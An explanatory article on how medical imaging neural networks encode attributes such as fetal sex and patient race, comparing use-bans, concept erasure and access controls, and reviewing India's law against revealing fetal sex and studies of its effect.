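# Restricting Uses or Removing Capabilities: How to Keep Medical Imaging Models from Revealing Forbidden Attributes

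## Forbidden attributes and three ways to protect them

Ultrasound lets a doctor check the organs of a fetus and measure its bones, and it usually shows the sex as well. In India a radiologist may see the sex but must not tell the parents, because families have used scans to find and abort female fetuses. In South First's *When ultrasounds go 8K, India’s sex-selection ban faces new test* (2026), the radiologist Mohammed Zeeshan Ali says that when he measures the thigh bone, the scanning head sometimes comes close to the genitals. If the machine saves an image that shows them, he keeps it out of the prints that patients take home. He knows the sex, and it is sometimes stored in a file, so only his conduct keeps it from the parents.

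A neural network trained on the same kind of scan can end up holding the same information as the radiologist. Bharadwaj KSS, founder of the radiology software company Endimension Technology, told South First that a tool trained on such scans "may technically know how to identify gender" even if its output never includes it. He also argued that "you cannot extract something that it has not been designed to reveal." His first point is plausible, and the second can be true for a user who sees only the tool's answers, but it is false for many users who can access the numbers inside the network.

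A forbidden attribute is one that a law or rule bars people from inferring or disclosing in a given setting, such as fetal sex in India. It is a kind of protected attribute, a personal characteristic such as race or sex on which law or policy limits decisions. A doctor reading a chest X-ray may know the patient's race, for example, but the diagnosis should not be worse because of it. People who want to protect such attributes disagree about whether to restrict what users do, what the model contains, or what leaves the machine and who may run it.

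### From pixels to an answer

To a computer, a scan is a grid of brightness values. A neural network passes these values through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up and applies a simple nonlinear step, such as setting negative totals to zero. The second-to-last layer outputs a much shorter list of numbers, called the embedding. In DenseNet-121, a network common in chest X-ray research, the embedding has 1,024 numbers. The final layer computes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it into an answer, such as an 80% chance of fluid around the lungs. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) writes the model as M = C ∘ E, where the encoder E turns an image x into an embedding z = E(x) and the classifier C turns z into the answer.

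Training adjusts the weights in both parts until the answers match the labels on the example images. Ordinary training has no step that removes information the answer does not need. The early layers learn fairly general features that serve many tasks. Song and Shmatikov compared networks trained to predict gender from face photographs with networks trained to predict race, and found very similar features in the early layers.

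They call the result overlearning, and one of their experiments shows that it depends little on the training examples. They trained a gender classifier on faces of a single race, ran it on faces of four races, and tried to infer race from the embeddings. They were right about 61 to 62% of the time, compared with 42.5% for always guessing the most common group. Training on all the races raised accuracy only slightly, to 62.2%.

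### Measuring what an embedding contains

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on embeddings to test whether they contain an attribute. Take an invented case: a model that judges whether a fetal scan is sharp enough for measuring the head, with an embedding of only two numbers. The final layer takes the first number as its sharpness score and gives the second a weight of zero. Six scans come out like this:

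| Scan | First number | Second number | Fetal sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | boy |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | boy |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 | boy |
| D | 0.9 | 0.6 | girl |
| E | 0.7 | 0.3 | girl |
| F | 0.2 | 0.2 | girl |

Someone who has the embeddings and knows the patients' sexes can train a probe, which will soon learn to rely on the second number. Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Three boys and three girls make nine boy-girl pairs, and the second number is higher for the boy in every pair except C and D, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. The sharpness score is higher for the boy in only four of the nine pairs, which gives 0.44. With so few scans, that is no different from guessing. A real test would score the probe on patients whose scans were not used to train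 it.

In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) ran such a test on a DenseNet-121 they had trained to detect disease in chest X-rays. They replaced the final layer, froze all the earlier ones, and trained the new layer to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUROC for distinguishing each group from the rest was 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.86 for Black patients and 0.84 for White patients.

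Researchers already run probes on fetal ultrasound foundation models for a harmless purpose, which is to identify the anatomical view in a scan. Foundation models here are encoders that one team trains on a large collection of images so that others can reuse them for new tasks. *General Methods Make Great Domain-specific Foundation Models* (2025) describes freezing such an encoder and training a simple classifier on top to sort scans into six view categories. *Benchmarking Ultrasound Foundation Models for Fetal Plane Classification* (2026) compares four models on a similar task, and FetalCLIP does best with its encoder frozen. The same procedure would test for a forbidden attribute if the view labels were replaced with fetal sex.

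A low probe score shows only that this kind of probe could not recover the attribute from the embedding. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) reports that a method comparing each patient with their nearest neighbours in the embedding predicted race at close to chance for almost all the models. A linear probe, which can only compute a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, failed on some, but a small neural network still detected race.

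High scores mislead in a different way, by suggesting that training taught the model about the attribute. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, probed a disease model for race and got AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.80. They got 0.77 to 0.79 from a network trained only on everyday photographs, and 0.67 to 0.75 from one with random weights. The scans themselves contain information about race, and almost any transformation preserves some of that information. The probe therefore cannot show that learning to detect disease taught the model about race, but someone who only wants to know a patient's race can use the information wherever it came from.

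### Encoded, used, disclosed

An attribute is encoded if some probe can recover it from the embedding. It is used if information about it changes the model's answer. It is disclosed if a person learns it. In the invented case, fetal sex is encoded but not used, because the second number has a weight of zero. If that weight were raised to 0.5, boys' scans would tend to score as sharper, and the model would be using sex even though nobody had learned the sex of any fetus. A radiologist who tells the parents the sex discloses it without using a model.

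Glocker and colleagues argue that a model can use an attribute only if a probe can recover it, but that a successful probe doesn't prove the model uses it. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference. The study subtracted from six models' embeddings the part that a linear formula could predict from a given attribute, retrained the classifier for findings such as an enlarged heart, and measured how far its AUROC fell. Probes scored 0.942 for sex, yet removing it lowered the classifier's AUROC by less than 0.001. For race, the probes scored 0.83 and the drop was 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to recover, at 0.774, but removing it lowered AUROC the most, by 0.018.

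The subtraction removes only linear traces. A small neural network could still recover sex at 0.97 and race at 0.91 from what remained, so a more flexible final layer could in principle use them. When Kim and colleagues repeated the exercise on five attributes with nonlinear removal, sex and race still mattered least.

### Three approaches to protection

A use-ban forbids using a tool for some purpose but leaves the tool capable of it. The best-known example is India's *Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques (Regulation and Prevention of Misuse) Act, 1994*, usually called the PCPNDT Act since its amendment in 2003. It bars people from determining or disclosing fetal sex, though ultrasound machines can still reveal it.

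Capability removal changes the model or the image so that nobody can read the attribute from it. In the invented case, this means deleting the second number. Real embeddings spread an attribute over many numbers, so researchers use concept erasure, a mathematical edit that makes the attribute unreadable to a stated class of probes. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) applied one such edit, LEACE, to the embeddings of RAD-DINO, a radiology foundation model. LEACE targets linear probes, and the AUROC of a linear probe for sex fell from 0.998 to 0.683. But a small neural network still predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.994, so whether the capability is gone depends on which probe is used.

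Controls on outputs and access limit what users can get from a model without changing what it has learned. An output filter blocks or masks the attribute in what the user sees. *A Deep Learning Approach for Masking Fetal Gender in Ultrasound Images* (2021) describes an earlier system that finds sex-revealing frames during a live scan and keeps them off the display. Girdhar Gyani, who heads an association of Indian hospitals, told ThePrint that his members want such masking software, partly because it would let trained technicians fill in for scarce radiologists.

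But hiding the genitals may not fully hide the sex of a fetus. *Automated Segmentation of Fetal Intracranial Volume in Three‐Dimensional Ultrasound Using Deep Learning* reports that the volume inside the skull is larger on average in boys than in girls at both 20 and 30 weeks. This difference is probably a weak clue to the sex of any one fetus, but the skull is well outside the area that a filter would cover.

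Access control limits who may own or run the machine or the model. South First reports that Indian clinics need permission to install ultrasound equipment, that only registered radiologists may operate it, and that regulators have so far refused to allow diagnostic AI for ultrasound.

### Four levels of access

How well each of these safeguards works depends on what the user can access. A user who can only send queries submits an image and gets back the product's answer. In the invented case, that user sees the sharpness score and learns nothing about sex. Bharadwaj's claim holds in this setting, provided that the answer does not depend on the attribute.

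A user with access to embeddings also gets the list of numbers. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, studied a model whose developers kept the weights private but offered an interface that took in chest X-rays and returned embeddings. Song and Shmatikov describe an attack in which the attacker collects images of people whose attribute is known, runs them through the encoder, and trains a classifier on the embeddings. The attacker then applies the classifier to the target's embedding, without needing the target's image.

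*Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) reports this kind of inference for patient sex on five models, none of which was trained to predict sex. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on men and on women, ranged from 0.68 to 0.95 across combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Anyone with a copy of the model's weights can read every layer, not just the last, and can retrain the model for a new purpose. Song and Shmatikov did this with new datasets only 2 to 10% as large as the original training set. Their gender classifier, retrained to recognise individual faces, beat a model trained from scratch on the same small dataset by as much as 15 percentage points. They also found that when an attribute was censored in one layer, other layers could still be used for retraining.

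The last level is the raw image or the scanner itself, where the user may not need the model to learn the attribute. *A Deep Learning Approach for Masking Fetal Gender in Ultrasound Images* cites a study in which clinicians who judged fetal sex from ultrasound were right 70.3% of the time at 11 weeks, 98.7% at 12 weeks and 100% at 13. A user without that skill could use software, since Kaplan, Ekinci and colleagues (2022), in *PFP-LHCINCA*, built an automatic classifier of fetal sex from ultrasound images. Radiologists cannot see race in a chest X-ray, however, so a person who has only the X-ray must find or train a model to infer it.

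### Biased diagnoses and people who want to know

The debate concerns two harms. The first occurs when a model relies on race to make a diagnosis. Nobody involved is trying to learn the patient's race, and they may not notice that it affects the result. Banerjee and colleagues warn that a model could misclassify every Black patient this way without radiologists being able to tell from the images.

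Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, offer some evidence for the warning. Three radiologists who tried to judge race from chest X-rays did barely better than guessing, while a linear probe on the frozen model CheXzero reached 0.78 for Black patients. CheXzero's rate of missed disease also varied more between groups than the radiologists' did. It is less clear that the encoded race causes those gaps. When Kim and colleagues removed the linear traces of race from their six models, the average gap in AUROC between racial groups went from 0.071 to 0.070. Checking for this harm means measuring error rates in each group and testing whether the answer uses race, because a model that encodes race without using it may do no damage.

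The other harm comes from people who want to learn the attribute, such as a parent who wants a son or a clinic that sells the answer. Someone who tries to get it despite the safeguards is an adversarial user. This person only needs sex to be encoded somewhere they can access, even if the model diagnoses boys and girls equally well and does not use sex in its answer. A final layer that ignores race can make a diagnosis fairer, but anyone with a probe can still recover race from the embedding. Conversely, a law against telling parents the sex of a fetus does not fix a model that misses heart defects more often in girls.

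## What imaging models learn about patients without being asked

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022) showed that AI models can identify a patient's race from an X-ray. Most radiologists had assumed that nobody could, a belief the paper describes as widely held but unspoken. Banerjee and colleagues' *Reading Race* was an early version of the same work. Other researchers have found that models can predict sex and age from many kinds of image, and some have tried to work out where the information comes from and whether it affects diagnoses.

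### Race in X-rays, CT scans and mammograms

Gichoya and colleagues trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone. They treat race as a social category, not a biological one. The main experiments used three chest X-ray collections covering about 209,000 patients: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and a private collection from Emory University in Atlanta. The team tested each network on new patients from its own collection and then on the other two collections, because a network that relies on patterns specific to one hospital usually does worse elsewhere. They also trained networks on CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the neck and hand.

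| Images | Patients per collection | AUROC, same collection | AUROC, other collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 53,073 to 90,518 | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.91 to 0.98 |
| Chest CT scans | 512 | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Neck X-rays | 997 | 0.91 | – |
| Hand X-rays | 691 | 0.87 | – |
| Mammograms | 27,160 | 0.81 | – |

The chest X-ray networks distinguished between Asian, Black and White patients, while the other networks distinguished only between Black and White patients. (Elsewhere the paper gives 0.91 for hand X-rays.) The study left out Hispanic patients because the datasets recorded that group differently.

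A network can score well by picking up something that merely varies with race, so the team tested several such explanations. One was body size, but a model that used only body mass index reached an AUROC of only 0.55. Breast density gave 0.54, or 0.61 together with age, compared with 0.81 for the mammograms. Another possible explanation was illness. For example, Black patients have higher rates of some heart diseases, so an enlarged heart might be a clue. But the diagnostic labels alone gave at most 0.61, and the networks still reached 0.91 to 0.95 on patients whose X-rays were labeled "no finding". A model that combined age, sex, disease and body size got no higher than 0.65.

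Bone density was a third possible explanation, since there is evidence that Black patients have denser bones on average, and dense bone looks brighter on an X-ray. The team clipped the brightest pixels in each image to hide the difference. The AUROC for identifying Black patients was still 0.96 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.95 on CheXpert.

These tests are good evidence against explanations based on the data hospitals record, but weaker evidence against explanations based on the underlying differences between patients. Body mass index, for example, is a single number, while an X-ray shows much more about a person's build. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of such features could account for part of the result, and that some bone may have stayed visible after the clipping.

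The researchers then filtered the images to find out where the information was. One filter kept the coarse shapes and removed the detail, and networks trained on these images did well until the blur became severe. Another filter removed the shapes and kept only fine texture, and networks trained on the results still did well on images that the team's radiologists could no longer recognize as X-rays.

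Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels made little difference, with AUROC still above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the networks did better than chance. Adding noise cut AUROC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring cut it to between 0.64 and 0.72. When each image was divided into a grid of nine squares, the networks still performed well with any one square removed, and in most cases they performed almost as well with a single square as with the whole image.

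The experiments by Gichoya and colleagues support the claim that models can still detect race after any cropping, blurring or shrinking that leaves an image useful to a doctor. They conclude more broadly that race is so hard to isolate that removing it from medical images could be impossible. However, they did not try editing a network's embeddings, which is how concept erasure works.

### What radiologists can see

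For the human side of the comparison, Gichoya and colleagues relied on what radiologists generally believe is possible. Yang and colleagues later tested that belief with the three radiologists whose guesses about race were little better than chance. Each had more than ten years of experience in chest imaging and judged the same 480 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, balanced by sex, age and race, with no other information about the patients. For each image, they chose one of two sexes, one of five age bands and one of four racial groups.

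The three radiologists did fairly well on sex and much worse on age. On the same images, a linear probe on CheXzero reached an AUROC of 0.92 for identifying women and 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40. The sample of radiologists was small, and people might improve with training, since none of the three had practised the task. But the test suggests that radiologists can often tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray without software, which is not true of race.

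### Sex and age in eyes and spines

Doctors photograph the retina, at the back of the eye, to screen people with diabetes for eye disease. Ophthalmologists did not think these photographs showed a patient's sex. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients (*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, 2017; journal version 2018). They tested the networks on 12,026 people from UK Biobank, a British research study, and 999 from an American screening service. The networks predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.97 in both groups.

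The networks also estimated age to within 3.3 years on average in the British group, compared with 7.1 years for guessing the average age every time. They predicted smoking less well, with an AUROC of 0.71. Heat maps of the regions that mattered for predicting sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) reports similar results, with an AUROC for sex of 0.93 from one eye and 0.95 from both, and age estimates accurate to within about three years.

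In all these experiments, the researchers gave the networks the patients' race or sex during training. The results prove that the images contain this information, but not that a network trained for another purpose would keep it.

### Networks trained for something else

In *Detecting Unforeseen Data Properties with Diffusion Autoencoder Embeddings using Spine MRI data*, Graf, Hunecke and colleagues (2024) give the clearest example of a network that learns patients' attributes without being trained to. They used scans of 11,186 people from the German National Cohort, a large health study. Their network, a diffusion autoencoder, received no labels and was trained only to compress each image into an embedding and rebuild the image from it. Yet a simple classifier trained on the embeddings identified sex correctly 98.8% of the time. Other simple models estimated age to within 3.8 years and height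 to within about 3 centimetres.

The best networks trained directly on the images and labels did only slightly better, at 99.9% for sex and 2.8 years for age. Graf and colleagues add that a radiologist would not be confident about either from a spine image alone. The embedding probably reveals this much partly because it has to preserve most of what makes a person's spine different from others in order to rebuild it. Two older kinds of network scored 87% and 88.5% for sex, and also did worse on age, height and weight. Better embeddings may therefore reveal more about patients, though a comparison of three networks is weak evidence for a trend.

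The errors in this study tended to recur in the same people. The embeddings placed 34 people with the opposite sex in all three regions of the spine, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such person. The team checked individual cases and found that the recorded sex was correct. Someone who relied on such a model would be right about nearly everyone but repeatedly wrong about the same few people.

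Networks trained to detect disease also keep this information. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that probes found information about age, race and sex in the second-to-last layer across separate models for four chest X-ray tasks, eye disease and skin disease. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) found in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, the journal version of their 2021 study, that a disease model trained only on White patients still gave race AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.79, about the same as a model trained on everyone. A model trained only on men gave an AUROC of more than 0.90 for sex.

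Foundation models have the same property, to varying degrees. Kim and colleagues' average of 0.83 for race comes from six models that ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. Four of the six had learned from general images rather than medical ones. Glocker and colleagues compared the embeddings of a chest X-ray foundation model with those of a disease model they had built. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023), they found significant differences between men and women, and between Asian and Black patients, in the features related to detecting disease. The differences between racial groups were larger in the foundation model than in the disease model.

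A network trained only to predict disease seems to retain less of an image's information about race than about sex. In their study of disease models, Glocker and colleagues also trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together. On average, its AUROC was higher than that of the probes on the disease-only network by about 0.17 for race and 0.07 for sex. So a network trained only to predict disease fails to capture much of the racial information in the image.

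The lowest recent figure comes from *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026). They trained a DenseNet-121 to detect disease in MIMIC-CXR, and probing it for race gave 0.64, compared with 0.80 to 0.86 in *Reading Race*. But they also dropped side views, kept one X-ray per patient, used a test set balanced by race and disease, and added Hispanic patients as a fourth group. In addition, they randomly rotated and flipped the training images, which earlier work had found to reduce this kind of encoding. It is hard to tell which of these changes mattered most.

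Gichoya and colleagues discuss a similar outlier, a study by Jabbour and colleagues that reached only 0.66 for race. The study used 1,296 patients and retrained just the last layers of an existing network. The figures near 0.98 come from networks that learned race directly from images. An X-ray is therefore usually more useful for identifying a patient's race than the embedding a disease model makes from it.

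### Where the information comes from

Anatomical differences best explain the results on sex. Graf and colleagues got the same results with another type of MRI scan of the same region, which suggests that the cause is the body and not the scanner. Their heat maps covered the whole spine, so they could not identify one bone or disc that reveals sex. They discussed the results with several radiologists and proposed many differences in hormones and growth that could cause the effect without being visible to the eye.

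It is less clear how the models detect race. Gichoya and colleagues looked for a feature of the body that would explain their results and did not find one. The mix of diseases in each group explains little on its own, because their networks also identified race well in patients with no recorded disease. The remaining candidate is the way hospitals take the images.

If patients of one race more often arrived through the emergency department, where staff use a portable machine to X-ray people lying in bed, a patient's position would be a clue to race unrelated to anatomy. Sutariya and Petersen cite a study by Lotter, *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), which found that technical settings such as the view position contribute a lot to race prediction. They also cite Burns and colleagues, who predicted race from only a count of how many pixels had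 each shade of grey. Exposure settings and patients' bodies both affect that count, so the clue to race could come from either.

Gichoya and colleagues had considered this possibility and thought it unlikely, because their networks still predicted race when all the images came from one type of machine or one hospital site. They also reasoned that the hospitals behind MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert imaged everyone in the same places and in the same way, presumably regardless of race. Lotter's finding challenges that presumption, because patients at a single hospital can still be X-rayed from different angles. Both results can be true if the networks predict race partly from the settings and partly from something in the body, but how much each contributes is unknown.

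Scans can record how they were made. In the German data, some images of the neck revealed the city where the scan took place. In Essen, staff or software had positioned a group of people about 43 millimetres away from where the other centres put them. In another city, the neck support flattened the curve of people's necks. Nobody intended the embeddings to contain this information, and Graf and colleagues warn that in a more extreme case it could help someone re-identify participants.

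Sutariya and Petersen tested which part of the X-ray reveals race by hiding everything outside the area around the lungs, or by cropping the image to a box around them. On new patients from MIMIC-CXR, neither changed the race probe's AUROC by more than 0.01. On CheXpert, which the model had not been trained on, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.57 with hiding and to 0.59 with cropping. The region outside the lungs may therefore hold some of the clues to race that carry over between hospitals. But hiding it also made the model worse at detecting disease on CheXpert, so its embeddings may have held less information of every kind.

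The source of the information affects what a hospital could do about it. Staff can standardise the angle and exposure of X-rays, and developers can choose training images so that these settings do not vary with race. Neither step would keep a model from detecting a patient's sex if the difference between the sexes really does extend along the whole spine.

### How much of it affects the diagnosis

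Glocker and colleagues also used the network they had trained on disease, sex and race together to study whether models use sex and race in diagnosis. It was no better at diagnosis than a network trained on disease alone, though it should have been if sex and race helped to detect disease. On CheXpert, its AUROC was 0.86 for both fluid around the lungs and "no finding", compared with 0.87 for the disease-only network.

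They then looked at the directions in which the embeddings varied most. In the combined network, the first direction mainly separated men from women, the second separated sick patients from healthy ones, and the third and fourth separated racial groups. Because these directions are at right angles, a final layer can detect disease while using little information about sex or race. Age, however, overlapped with disease in the network trained on disease alone. Younger patients clustered with the healthy ones, as expected, since illness becomes more common with age.

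Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the disease model used race, but they could not exclude a weak effect. However, at the same threshold, the model detected fluid around the lungs in 77% of White patients who had it but only 71% of Black patients. This gap remained after they resampled the test patients to balance race, age and how common the disease was, though a similar gap for "no finding" disappeared on CheXpert. They suggest that errors in the original diagnoses may be partly responsible.

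Kim and colleagues suggest that models use an attribute partly because it is associated with the finding in the hospital's records. Across 24 patient attributes and ten findings, the strength of that association explained about half of the variation in how much accuracy a classifier lost without the attribute. How well a probe could detect the attribute added very little to the explanation. Consistent with this, removing age, which is associated with many chest findings, lowered AUROC by 0.012, while removing sex, which is only weakly associated with them, made almost no difference.

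Race fits this pattern less well. Its average association with the findings was about as strong as age's, yet removing it reduced performance only an eighth as much. Kim and colleagues say that the association is concentrated in a few findings and comes largely from illnesses that are more common in some groups, such as heart disease. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means that a model could rely on those illnesses and produce different results by race without using race itself. Their experiments also kept the foundation models frozen, whereas hospitals often use models that developers have trained further for a specific task. That training could change how much a model uses the attributes it encodes.

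*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* describes another way to test whether models use an attribute. Shortcut testing checks whether fairness between groups varies with how strongly models encode that attribute. If stronger encoding comes with larger gaps between groups, the models are probably using the attribute as a shortcut.

A simpler test compares the weights directly. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) starts from the fact that the final layer has a list of weights for each answer, one for each number in the embedding. A linear probe has such a list too. If the two lists point in the same direction, the model and the probe rely on the same features. The measure is the cosine similarity:

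cos(a, p) = (a · p) / (|a| |p|)

The weights for the model's answer form the list a, and the probe's weights form the list p. The dot product a · p is the sum of the products of matching weights, and |a| and |p| are the lengths of the lists when drawn as arrows. A similarity of 0 means that the arrows are at right angles, and 1 means that they point the same way. In the invented fetal scan example, the sharpness score has the weights (1, 0), and a probe that used only the second number would have the weights (0, 1), so the dot product and the similarity are both 0. If the sharpness score also had a weight of 0.5 on the second number, the similarity would rise to 0.5 / √1.25, or about 0.45. With real embeddings, the method first discards directions in which the images hardly vary.

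The study applied this to a network that sorts fetal ultrasound images into views of the head, abdomen, thigh bone and chest. A probe could identify which scanner had made an image with an AUROC of 0.91, but the similarity between the scanner weights and the view weights was close to zero, so the network had encoded the scanner without using it to classify views. To check that the method would detect a real shortcut, the researchers trained new networks on a skewed set of images in which most examples of each view came from one scanner (700 of 1,000 for thigh bones). The similarity between the scanner and view weights was higher in these networks.

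They also examined SA-SonoNet, a model that predicts preterm birth from ultrasound images of the mother's cervix. Its prediction aligned moderately with cervical length, which doctors use to judge the same risk, and only weakly with the scanner. It also aligned strongly with birth weight, which would make medical sense, but the researchers dismiss this result because the probe for birth weight was so poor. The method covers only linear use, and a high similarity does not show which of the two tasks depends on the other. Still, it needs only a trained probe and the model's final weights, so it is a practical way for developers to check whether a diagnosis relies on a protected attribute.

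### Fetal sex in views that do not show the genitals

The evidence on fetal sex is much thinner than the evidence on adults. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* used images of the parts of the body that matter here, but fetal sex was not among the eleven other attributes for which it ran probes. The results for those attributes show that a fetal ultrasound network does not encode everything about a pregnancy:

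| Attribute | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|
| Scanner | 0.91 |
| Weeks of pregnancy | 0.80 |
| Hospital | 0.77 |
| Mother's body mass index | 0.64 |
| Mother's ethnicity | 0.59 |
| Mother's age | 0.51 |
| Mother's smoking | 0.51 |

The test for ethnicity would probably have missed a weak signal. A network trained directly to predict ethnicity was right 89% of the time but had an AUROC of 0.46, which suggests that nearly all the mothers belonged to one group and the network mostly guessed that group. Sex should be easier to test, since roughly half of all fetuses are male.

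The adult results make it plausible that a network could encode fetal sex from the head or abdomen. Sex has been the easiest protected attribute to recover from almost every kind of scan, including those where radiologists would not expect to see it. But many differences between adult men and women develop at puberty, so a fetal spine or skull may contain much less information about sex than an adult one, although skull volume is at least one clue.

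These studies do not test whether models can detect fetal sex in views without the genitals. How much any signal would reveal depends on its strength. A parent would learn almost nothing from a probe with an AUROC of 0.6. At 0.98, which Gichoya and colleagues found for race in chest X-rays, hiding the genitals on the screen would do little to conceal the sex from someone with a trained model and the rest of the scan.

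## The case for banning the use: laws on revealing fetal sex

A use-ban restricts what people do with information about a fetus's sex, so it applies equally whether the clue lies in the genitals, the skull or an embedding. Ultrasound helps doctors find malformations, date a pregnancy and prepare for a difficult birth. Supporters of a use-ban argue that in most pregnancies it does no harm if the images also show the sex, and that harm follows when someone tells the sex to a family that will abort a girl. They therefore want the law to forbid telling families the sex and to leave doctors with the best machine they can get.

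Sex selection before birth does enough harm to justify a criminal law. *Is sex ratio at birth an appropriate measure of prenatal sex selection?* cites estimates that the practice has prevented more than 30 million female births, mostly in Asia.

A law can also permit disclosure for some reasons and not others. Some inherited disorders, such as Duchenne muscular dystrophy, mainly affect boys, so a doctor sometimes needs to know the sex of a fetus. A law can allow that and still punish a clinic that sells the same information to parents who want a son, whereas a scanner that could not show the sex would prevent both uses. If the danger passes, a country can also end the ban without replacing any equipment, as South Korea did in 2024.

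The case for a ban depends on whether it changes what people do. India and South Korea have each had one for decades, and economists have tried to estimate how many girls were born because of India's ban.

### Four steps in Indian law

India legalised abortion on limited grounds in 1971. A few years later, doctors began using amniocentesis, which tests a sample of the fluid around the fetus, to detect abnormalities. The test also reveals the sex of the fetus, and a network of private clinics grew up to sell it for that purpose. In 1978 the government banned sex determination in public health facilities, but private clinics could still offer it.

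Ultrasound then made sex determination cheaper. *Can legal bans on sex detection technology reduce gender discrimination?* (Dasgupta and Sharma, 2021) notes that a scan cost half as much as amniocentesis and that clinics could carry some of the machines to remote villages. Campaigners in Maharashtra, the western state that includes Mumbai, pressed for a wider ban. In 1988 the state became the first to forbid sex determination in private clinics as well as public ones.

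Parliament then passed the PCPNDT Act. According to the official record, India Code's *The Pre-conception and Pre-natal Diagnostic Techniques (Prohibition of Sex Selection) Act, 1994* (1994), it was enacted on 20 September 1994 and came into force on 1 January 1996. The Act did not cover Jammu and Kashmir, which passed its own law in 2002.

The 2001 census showed that the proportion of girls had fallen again, and after a public outcry Parliament strengthened the Act. The amendment, which took effect on 14 February 2003, extended the ban to methods used before conception, gave officials wide powers to search clinics and seize equipment, and tightened control over who could buy and run a machine. It was still meant to protect ordinary medical use, since the statement of purpose in CaseMine's *Pre-natal Diagnostic Techniques etc. Amendment Act, 2002* (2002) says the law was to stop misuse of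 the techniques while "ensuring their scientific use for which they are intended."

### What the Act forbids and allows

Section 6 of the Act, as published on the legal database Indian Kanoon, bans anyone from using prenatal diagnostic techniques, including ultrasound, "for the purpose of determining the sex of a foetus." Section 5 bans communicating the sex to the pregnant woman or her relatives "by words, signs or in any other manner." This covers a nod or a coloured sweet as well as a plain statement. In 1994 the ban on communicating the sex applied only to the person conducting the procedure, and the amendment extended it to everyone.

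The two bans cover different situations. Section 6 does not obviously apply to a radiologist who sees the fetus's genitals by accident, because he did not scan the patient to determine the sex, but section 5 still forbids him to tell the parents. A clinic that scans to find out the sex breaks section 6 even if it never tells anyone the result.

Section 22 bans advertising fetal sex determination, which makes it harder for clinics and families to find each other. Without the ban, a clinic could offer the service openly, and inspectors would have to prove what someone said in a private room.

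The medical exceptions list permitted purposes. Doctors may use prenatal techniques to look for genetic, metabolic and chromosomal disorders, certain malformations present from birth, and sex-linked disorders, for which the sex of the fetus can be medically relevant.

Summaries of the Act disagree about the fines for repeat offenders, probably because it sets one scale for doctors and another for people who seek the service. A doctor faces up to three years in prison and a fine of up to 10,000 rupees for a first conviction, and up to five years and 50,000 rupees for a later one. A convicted doctor can also lose their medical licence, which is probably a greater threat than the fine. Someone who seeks the service faces the same prison terms but fines of up to 50,000 and 100,000 rupees. Unless someone proves otherwise, a court must presume that a pregnant woman's husband or relatives compelled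 her to seek it.

### Measuring the effect of the law

In Indian censuses, the child sex ratio, or the number of girls per 1,000 boys aged 0 to 6, fell from 964 in 1971 to 945 or 953 in 1991 (published figures differ), 927 in 2001 and 914 in 2011. Many people concluded that the ban had failed. In 2011 India's home secretary, G.K. Pillai, said that 40 years of measures had had no impact on the ratio.

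Nandi and Deolalikar (2013), in *Does a Legal Ban on Sex-Selective Abortions Improve Child Sex Ratios?*, objected that the ratio might have fallen further without the Act. To estimate how much further, they compared states where the ban was new with Maharashtra, which already had a very similar law. If the national ban worked, the ratio should have fallen less in those states than in Maharashtra between 1991 and 2001.

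They matched villages across the two censuses, more than half a million in all, and fitted this equation:

yⱼₜ = τLawⱼₜ + αⱼ + βₜ + γINFⱼₜ + δXⱼₜ + εⱼₜ

Here yⱼₜ is the child sex ratio in village j in year t. Law is 1 if a ban was in force and 0 if not, so it is 1 in both years in Maharashtra but goes from 0 to 1 elsewhere. αⱼ covers everything about a village that stays the same over the decade, such as local custom, and βₜ covers changes common to all villages. INF covers facilities such as schools, clinics and electricity, X covers literacy, caste, farmland and population, and ε is what remains unexplained. The coefficient of interest, τ, is the effect of the law.

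Subtracting the 1991 equation from the 2001 equation removes αⱼ, since it is the same in both years:

Δyⱼ = τΔLawⱼ + λ + γΔINFⱼ + δΔXⱼ + Δεⱼ

Δ is the change between the censuses, and λ is the change common to all villages. ΔLaw is 0 in Maharashtra and 1 everywhere else. If we ignore facilities and population characteristics, τ is the average change elsewhere minus the average change in Maharashtra, which is why economists call the method difference-in-differences.

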